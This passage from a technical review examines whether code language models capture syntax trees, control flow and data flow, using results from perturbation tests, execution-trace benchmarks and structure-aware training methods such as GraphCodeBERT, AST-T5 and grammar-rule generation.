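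The researchers also compared vectors for whole programs. They made one version by swapping the branches and changing the operator to match, and another by swapping the branches but keeping the old operator, which makes the program wrong. The faulty version shares more text with the original, but its vector was further from the original's than the correct version's was, by about 19 percent in GraphCodeBERT. Some of that distance may only reflect how rare such faulty conditions are in real code.

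### Completing rewritten code

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, applied the same idea to decoders. They took correct Python solutions to programming problems, rewrote them without changing what they do, and cut the original and the rewritten version at the same place. Ten models from the Llama 2, Code Llama, PaLM 2 and StarCoder families then completed both, and unit tests decided whether each result worked. The measure is

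effect = average of |pass(rewritten) − pass(original)|

where pass is 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. As with TokDrift's sensitivity, changes for the better count as much as changes for the worse. The average leaves out problems on which a model failed both times. The table gives the lowest and highest effect among the ten models, in percent:

| Rewrite | Pairs | HumanEval and MBPP | CodeContests |
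|---|---|---|---|
| Random variable names | 1,724 | 12–25 | 13–29 |
| Names shuffled among the variables | 1,724 | 15–29 | 16–25 |
| Branches of an `if` exchanged | 1,103 | 16–25 | 26–33 |
| Independent statements exchanged | 1,624 | 5–13 | 5–13 |
| New name from a variable's second definition onward | 299 | 5–22 | 18–34 |

The third rewrite is the hardest to complete by repeating a familiar pattern, because the prompt stops right after the reversed condition and the model has to write the branches in the opposite order. The last rewrite concerns data flow. If a program reuses `list1` for a second, unrelated list, the rewrite gives the second list its own name. Only 22 of the pairs for this rewrite come from HumanEval and MBPP, so the first range in that row is unreliable.

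Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models lack understanding of control flow and data flow. Their data are also consistent with a weaker conclusion, since even the largest effect leaves two thirds of the results unchanged. Larger models mostly did better. Training on code helped with rewrites involving names but not consistently with the others.

In StarCoder's training data, `==` is 3.9 times as common as `!=`. Replacing `==` with `!=` changed the model's correctness by 13.2 percent, while the reverse replacement changed it by 7.4 percent. The frequencies of `>` and `<=` differ by a similar factor, and replacing `>` with `<=` changed correctness by 16.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the reverse. Reversing a condition is the same logical step in both directions, so a model that followed only the logic should do about equally well either way. The rewrites therefore partly measure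 how familiar the new text looks to the model.

### When a name changes its meaning

Python lets a program reassign even its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to set a name's usual meaning against the meaning the program gives it:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
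```

After the first line, `len` prints and `print` measures length, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The researchers built 1,000 such cases from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct and ordinary bodies. Every model, including those in the GPT-3, OPT and CodeGen families, preferred the ordinary body in every case. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred it more strongly. The CodeGen models, which were trained on code, showed almost no trend with size.

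Chat models instead had to choose between the two versions of a program. The Claude models then available from Anthropic chose correctly in 10 to 18 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4 percent.

The correct answer depends on a data-flow edge from the first line to each call. A larger model's training data contains far more normal uses of `len`, which may explain why the preference was stronger in larger models. But a wrong choice doesn't show that the model failed to detect the edge. Suppose the ordinary body is a million times as probable as the other without the swap and a hundred times as probable with it. The swap has then reduced the ratio by a factor of 10,000, but the model still scores zero. Measuring the probabilities of the same bodies with and without the first line would distinguish a model that ignores the swap from one that responds too weakly to change its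 choice.

These models are now several generations old, and more recent evidence on misleading names comes from *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6. Its test programs include physics code with wrong names, such as "attraction" for a repulsive force. In readable code, the model identified the reversal from the signs in the formulas. When it had to restore obfuscated code, it kept the wrong names, even "combustion" for repulsion. A wrong name in the restored code shows that the formula didn't determine the name, though the model may still have interpreted the formula correctly.

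### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can also predict a program's output correctly for a bad reason. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave nine models 479 Python programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Each model had to predict an output and explain it, and experienced programmers judged the explanations behind the right answers:

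| Model | Right answers | Share of these with a flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

Half of some small models' right answers came with faulty reasoning, while the two frontier models of late 2025 almost never had this problem. The judging looks lenient, though. Most models got another try after a wrong answer. GraniteCode first answered that `isAcronym(['an', 'apple'], 'a')` returns True, then switched to False, the only other possibility. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present its reasoning as sound, although the explanation gives the first letters of the two words as "an" instead of "aa". Several models, including GPT-5.2 in one published example, also wrote the answer before the explanation, so the explanation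 may not describe how the model reached the answer.

The same study rewrote the programs in five ways that preserve their behavior. These are the percentages of programs with a correct prediction:

| Rewrite | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| New variable names | 76.6 | 98.5 | 68.1 |
| `a < b` written as `b > a` | 58.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| `if` and `else` exchanged | 50.7 | 78.3 | 71.4 |
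| `for` turned into `while` | 49.1 | 72.4 | 55.3 |
| Last passes of a loop written out | 18.4 | 29.0 | 29.6 |

The scores in the last row may be low simply because the rewrite fitted few of the programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska read them as a severe weakness in even the best models, but they don't report how many programs each rewrite fits, and the percentages seem to be shares of all the programs. Under the last rewrite, all nine models, weak or strong, kept between 24 and 33 percent of their original scores. That is what one would expect if the rewrite fitted about 30 percent of the programs and changed few answers.

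Comparing two models on the same rewrite avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 solved 98.5 percent of the programs with new variable names, so nearly all programs must have had a renamed version, yet Gemini 3 failed on about 30 percent of them. With `for` turned into `while`, at least 72.4 percent of the programs must have had a rewritten version, and Gemini 3 solved only 55.3 percent. So either the wording of the code affected Gemini 3, or it ran into a technical problem such as the five-minute time limit. GPT-5.2's figures are compatible with almost no loss. Both models may have seen the original programs in training. Qwen2.5-Coder's score may have risen because each program had up to two renamed versions, which gave the model two chances.

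### Listing the lines that run

Predicting an output doesn't require the model to get the path right. Beger and Dutta (2025), in *CoCoNUT*, asked for the path itself, as a list of line numbers in the order in which the program executes them. For `sum_positive` the lists would be:

```
[3, -1, 4]    2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6
[-1, -2]      2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 6
```

This tests control flow fairly directly, because the program text stays the same and only the input determines when line 5 appears. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got an average of 65.7 percent of the paths through HumanEval solutions right, and it got every path right for 47 percent of the problems. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed either figure.

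Accuracy fell steeply as paths got longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 94 percent of the shortest paths, 56 percent of those with 10 to 25 lines and 2 percent of those with more than 40. The accumulation of small errors over many lines would explain much of that decline. A model that gets each line right 96 percent of the time will get all the lines right in 66 percent of ten-line paths and 20 percent of forty-line paths.

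Beger and Dutta also tested 66 recursive programs, 20 concurrent ones and 40 that use classes and inheritance. The best average accuracy was 3 percent for recursion, 1 percent for concurrency and 20 percent for the object-oriented programs. These programs are longer and have longer paths, so the scores don't isolate the difficulty of recursion itself. Some errors concern tracing conventions more than control flow. In a sample of 90 paths through HumanEval solutions, 20 percent went wrong on lines such as `else`, which mark a block but never appear in Python's trace.

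Writing a function and tracing it were separate skills for Llama 3.1 70B. The model solved 80 percent of the HumanEval problems, but how hard a problem was to solve had almost no relation to how hard it was to trace, with a rank correlation between −0.09 and 0.06.

These scores are now out of date, as is the 20 percent that *CodeSense* (2025) reported for Claude 3.5 on predicting the output of three-statement blocks of real Python. Newer models are tested on harder tasks. In *CodeAlchemy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted only 5.6 percent of execution traces exactly, but the test was deliberately limited to the 75 hardest samples in each of 14 languages. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026), models predict which functions call which, and the correct answers come from running the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average F1 of 72.9 percent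 across three languages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 31.8 percent, mainly because it left out most of the calls.

Another two-sided test changes the input instead of the program. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) first ask a model which lines run for a given input, then ask it to change the input to reach a branch the first one missed. For `sum_positive([-1, -2])`, lines 2, 3, 4 and 6 run, and any list with a positive number reaches line 5. Across 445 such pairs and 13 models, doing well on one question didn't ensure success on both. If the two answers are independent, some drop is unavoidable, since a model that gets each question right 80 percent of the time would get both right only 64 percent of the time. Still, the second question is hard to answer from a memorized input-output pair.

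### One pass, written reasoning and running the code

Most current models can reason in writing before they answer, so they can look up a variable's latest value in their notes instead of working out which assignment supplied it. A correct answer after pages of notes is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contained the program's structure from the start. A short answer without notes is a better test, although *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that even a short answer takes one pass through the network for each token.

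*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compares the two conditions directly. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard contest problems, and the models may not run any code. Each case has four questions: the output for an input that leads to a short run, the output of the same code for a longer run, and the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and just after it. In one case, the short run goes through a loop 5 times and the long one 1,002 times. These are the percentages of correct answers:

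| Model and setting | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
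| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With reasoning, frontier models of 2026 can trace most short runs of difficult programs without executing the code. But on a library routine for optimizing flows through a network, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other model answered any correctly.

The rows with little or no reasoning bear on implicit structure, but they are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's 46.2 percent on short runs may include problems it recognized, since the contest problems are public. The near-zero scores inside loops could occur even if the network represents every branch and assignment correctly, because the value of a variable after 501 passes can depend on hundreds of sequential steps, which may be too many for a network of fixed depth. Programs with more independent paths did not consistently cause more errors, which suggests that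 following branches may not be the main obstacle.

An edit like the one to `sum_positive` would be more informative, because the program's run is short and both versions take about the same number of steps. Testing a current model on many such edits to small programs, with reasoning switched off, would show whether it detects the change in nesting in the few forward passes that produce the answer.

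Being better at predicting execution also seems to help little with practical programming, at least in one experiment with Meta's Code World Model, which learns from traces, or records of running programs. Adding Python traces to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter version raised its output prediction score on the CRUXEval benchmark from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but the share of real software issues it resolved went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent. The released model has 32 billion parameters and learned from traces of more than 120 million functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026).

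Models rarely have to predict what code does, because they can run it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. An agent doing such a port can compile each piece, run the tests and read the error messages. If it mistakes which assignment supplies a value and a test catches the mistake, it can try again. We therefore can't tell from the finished port how often the model had the structure right when it first wrote a line. Counting the edits that passed their tests on the first try would give a better estimate.

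## Models that are given the tree or the data flow

Another way to find out how much structure a model learns from plain tokens is to give it the syntax tree or the data flow and see whether it improves. If the model already recovers both completely, the added structure should hardly help. A large gain would suggest that the model had not recovered some of that structure.

Whether a model improves when it is given the tree doesn't show whether it can work out the tree on its own. A model that can do so may need several layers for it, and supplying the tree frees those layers for other work. If a model doesn't improve, it may still never work out the tree, because the task may not require it.

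### Tree distances in the attention step

Chirkova and Troshin trained six-layer transformers from scratch on Python and JavaScript. Each input was a list of the syntax tree's nodes, with each parent before its children. A node has a type, such as `Assign`, and often a value, such as `total`. Names were not split into subword tokens.

The standard method, sequential relative attention, learns a vector for each distance in the list. Tree relative attention uses the path through the tree instead, counted in steps up and steps down. From the last `total` in `sum_positive`, the two measures give:

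| Other node | Distance in the list | Path in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| `total`, line 2 | 13 | 2 up, 2 down |
| `total`, line 5 | 3 | 2 up, 4 down |

Each type of path has one learned number r, which raises or lowers the usual attention score a before the softmax:

α(i,j) ∝ exp(a(i,j) + r(i,j))

The models had three tasks. One was to find a wrongly used variable, such as `return x` instead of `return total`, and point to a place where the right one occurs. The others were to name a function and to predict the next value in the list. These are the scores, in percent:

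| Distances supplied | Variable repair | Function naming | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, list only | 81.4 | 35.7 | 54.5 |
| Python, list and tree | 81.6 | 35.4 | 54.9 |
| JavaScript, list only | 76.5 | 24.6 | 64.1 |
| JavaScript, list and tree | 76.3 | 24.7 | 64.8 |

Only the gains in predicting the next value, 0.4 and 0.7 points, are larger than the variation between training runs. Tree distances helped much more with predicting the next node's type, which depends on its parent and siblings.

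The baseline already receives the node types in tree order, so the small gains don't show that a tree adds little to plain text. The tree distances were also limited to a single number per path, because each program has its own set of paths and storing a whole vector for each would have taken too much memory.

Removing the node types had a larger effect, lowering repair accuracy from 81.6 to 71.6 percent in Python and from 75.6 to 60.3 percent in JavaScript. But the remaining input contains less information than source code. For example, `total = 0` becomes `total 0`, because the equals sign, which plain tokens would include, exists only as the node type Assign.

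### Programs without names

Chirkova and Troshin also replaced every name that a programmer had chosen with a placeholder, using the same placeholder for each occurrence, so that `total += x` might become `var2 += var3`. Unlike the renaming tests of finished models, this experiment trains the model on the altered code. The model can't use the meaning of names and has to rely on syntax and on which placeholders recur:

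| Task | Python, names | Python, placeholders | JavaScript, names | JavaScript, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable repair | 81.6 | 81.7 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Function naming | 35.7 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| Next value | 54.6 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 60.8 |

A transformer can therefore repair variables just as well from syntax and repetition alone. Placeholders did better in some cases partly because names were kept whole, so about a quarter of the values were too rare for the vocabulary and became a single "unknown" symbol. Subword tokens avoid this problem.

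When the researchers removed all information about position, repair accuracy on Python with placeholders fell from 81.7 to 12.4 percent. This shows that the arrangement of the nodes matters, but it doesn't show that the tree itself matters, because removing position also removed the order of the list. The score for function naming fell only from 25.3 to 23.3 percent. A model can apparently guess a name from the kinds of node a function contains, so this task would be a poor test of any method of supplying the tree.

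### Data-flow edges as a training task

GraphCodeBERT receives data flow instead of a tree. Its input contains the comment, the code, and then an extra node for each variable occurrence in the program. A mask lets each node attend only to itself, to the nodes its value comes from, and to the code token it represents. The code tokens attend to one another as usual.

Guo and colleagues added two tasks to the usual prediction of hidden tokens. For edge prediction, they pick 20 percent of the nodes, block the attention along their edges, and train the model to distinguish the missing edges from an equal number of false ones. Node alignment does the same for the links between nodes and code tokens. Both use the same probability and loss:

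p(i,j) = σ(h(i) · h(j))

loss = −Σ [y(i,j) · log p(i,j) + (1 − y(i,j)) · log(1 − p(i,j))]

The function σ turns the dot product of two hidden states into a number between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a real edge and 0 for a false one. If the model gives the real edge between the `total` on line 5 and the one on line 6 a probability of 0.9, the loss increases by 0.11, compared with 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. The dot product is the same in either order, so the score shows whether two occurrences are linked but not which way the value flows.

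Guo and colleagues compared their model with CodeBERT. In code search, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right function rose from CodeBERT's 0.693 to 0.713. The share of bugs fixed exactly rose from 16.4 to 17.3 percent in short functions and from 5.2 to 9.1 percent in longer ones. Translation between Java and C# hardly changed.

This comparison favors GraphCodeBERT, which started from CodeBERT's finished weights and trained for another 200,000 batches. The version "without data flow" has exactly CodeBERT's search scores in all six languages, so it was probably CodeBERT without the extra training. The search score was 0.707 without only edge prediction and 0.703 without only node alignment. If those versions trained as long as the full model, each task adds about 0.01 or less.

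Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, provide a more even comparison. They compared 15 older code models and retrained all of them except CodeT5 on the same data for 500,000 steps each, with six layers per encoder or decoder. GraphCodeBERT took only 3 percent longer per step than CodeBERT. The measures differ between tasks, but higher is always better:

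| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Code search | 26.96 | 33.38 |
| Finding programs that do the same thing | 80.78 | 83.51 |
| Translation, C# to Java | 55.49 | 58.87 |
| Bug fixing, longer functions | 5.61 | 7.92 |
| Completion | 72.12 | 72.64 |
| Code from a description | 17.76 | 18.02 |
| Summaries of Python | 18.13 | 18.11 |

Data flow helped most with search and hardly at all with completing, generating or summarizing code. For those last three tasks, both encoders needed a new decoder that had not been trained on the data-flow tasks, which may have hidden some of the benefit. A plain decoder of the same size, trained only to predict the next token of code, reached 75.42 on completion and 19.22 on generating code from a description, so a training objective that suited the task helped more here than data flow did.

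### Using the tree to choose what to hide

A parser can also shape training without changing the model's input. In *AST-T5*, Gong, Elhoushi and Cheung (2024) trained an encoder-decoder with 277 million parameters to restore hidden pieces of code. The usual method hides random stretches, which in `sum_positive` might cover `0:` and the start of the next line. AST-T5 hides complete subtrees, such as `x > 0` or the whole `if` statement. It also splits long files into chunks at the points that break the fewest constructs.

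With the same data and computing power, cutting the code at better places raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 5.2 to 7.2 percent, and hiding subtrees instead of random stretches raised it to 9.6 percent. Hiding 25 percent of the tokens instead of 15 then raised it to 14.0 percent, so half of the total gain came from a change unrelated to trees. The other half amounts to about seven of the 164 problems. Some of that half may be due to length, because a hidden subtree can have up to 100 tokens, while the random stretches average three.

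Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*, applied the idea to decoders with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In this kind of training, the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the middle. The two versions of each model had the same data and number of training steps. One had random gaps, and the other had gaps that nearly always matched subtrees:

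| Test | 1B, random | 1B, tree | 8B, random | 8B, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 11.6 | 15.9 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| MBPP+ | 31.5 | 35.3 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Filling in algorithm blocks | 28.2 | 33.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| Filling in control flow | 36.1 | 41.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Filling in library calls | 56.1 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 70.3 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test whether a model can write complete short programs. In four of the five tests, the gain from tree-aware training was at least as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. In the fifth, it was 0.3 points smaller. This is the best evidence that the benefit doesn't disappear with scale, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

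However, a third 1-billion-parameter model, trained only from left to right, scored 15.9 on HumanEval+ and 34.5 on MBPP+, almost the same as the tree-aware model. For writing whole programs, then, the tree mainly prevented the damage that random gaps cause. Random gaps can start in the middle of a name, which also creates unusual subword splits. Gaps that only respected token or line boundaries might therefore bring some of the same benefit, and Gong and colleagues call for a more careful comparison with them.

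### Writing grammar rules instead of tokens

Structure can also be part of the output. In *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a program as the sequence of grammar rules that builds its tree. For `total = 0`, the sequence contains rules for an assignment with a name and a number, and ordinary subword tokens for `total` and `0`. A converter then turns the finished tree into code.

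Earlier experiments of this kind used models with fewer than 220 million parameters. Liang and colleagues started from two existing models with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained each further on about 10 billion tokens of Python, once as plain tokens and once as grammar rules. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Starting model | HumanEval, tokens | HumanEval, rules | MBPP, tokens | MBPP, rules |
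|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43.9 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

These are the largest gains of any method here at equal data, even though both models had previously seen only plain tokens. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that generating tree nodes guarantees well-formed programs, but this guarantee can't explain the gains, because the token versions made almost no syntax errors.

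Liang and colleagues argue that rules make small but important differences easier to notice. In one example, adding a pair of parentheses takes two edits to the token sequence and six to the rule sequence. Across pairs of faulty and corrected programs, the average was 14.3 edits with tokens and 27.4 with rules. But edit distances tend to be larger in any representation that uses more symbols per program. Longer sequences would also give the model more steps of computation per program, so models trained on the same data wouldn't use the same amount of compute.

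The order of the rules may also help. A decoder that reads plain text can't place the `x` on line 4 in the tree until it has seen the next token. In a rule sequence, the parent node comes first, so the decoder already has that part of the tree. If this is the reason for the gain, the token model lacks information about code it hasn't written yet, and it may still represent the finished tree well.

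### What a gain or a null result can mean

Supplying structure can speed up learning without adding anything the model couldn't learn from more data. The 1-billion-parameter model with tree-aware gaps reached the random-gap model's level after 50 to 70 percent of the training tokens. *CODEBLOCK* (2026) uses a parser to help choose which parts of the code a model learns from, and training on 6.9 percent of the tokens gave better average results than training on all of them. OpenCoder, a plain-token model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on over 900 billion tokens, solved fewer HumanEval problems than Liang and colleagues' grammar models but more MBPP problems. After instruction tuning, it was within a point of the better grammar model on both benchmarks.

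A grammar or tree format could also help a model simply by bringing related parts of the code closer together, if the format uses fewer tokens than the original code. *Token Sugar* (2025) replaces common code patterns with shorthand, which reduces the number of tokens without changing what the program does.

A failure to improve is just as ambiguous, because a large tree's size can hurt a model more than its information helps. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation*, found that models given syntax trees did worse overall than models given tokens at detecting duplicate code, searching and summarizing. But the results depended on how they prepared the trees. The parser that produced the smallest trees worked best of the four they tested. Guo and colleagues likewise found that adding a syntax tree lowered search scores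 on short inputs, while data flow helped at every length.

A useful control would be to give the model a tree of the same size with its edges shuffled. If the shuffled tree helped just as much, the gain from the real tree would have to come from something other than its structure.

Gains also vary with the task. *GraphAlignCoder* (2026), which uses program graphs during fine-tuning, solved 50 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 33 for fine-tuning on code alone. On the full BigCodeBench, which tests individual functions, it solved 363, compared with 354. The method also uses proof graphs, so the larger gain can't be attributed to program structure alone.

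### Why leading models still read plain tokens

Liang and colleagues note that both general models and those built for programming, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-Coder, represent code as ordinary token sequences. These models can write working programs without a syntax tree in their input or output, but this doesn't show whether they rebuild the tree internally or would improve if they had one.

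Plain tokens also have the practical advantage that one format covers prose, code that doesn't parse and every programming language. The models of Liang and colleagues were trained only on Python. Gong and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of the code files in their GitHub data were valid. That is enough for choosing gaps during training, but a programmer who asks for help often has an unfinished line or a syntax error.

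A model that reads plain tokens may still have learned from a parser. For example, a later stage of Qwen2.5-Coder's training used syntax trees to choose which gaps in the code the model would learn to fill. If a probe finds a tree in such a model, some of that structure may come from the parser rather than from predicting text alone.
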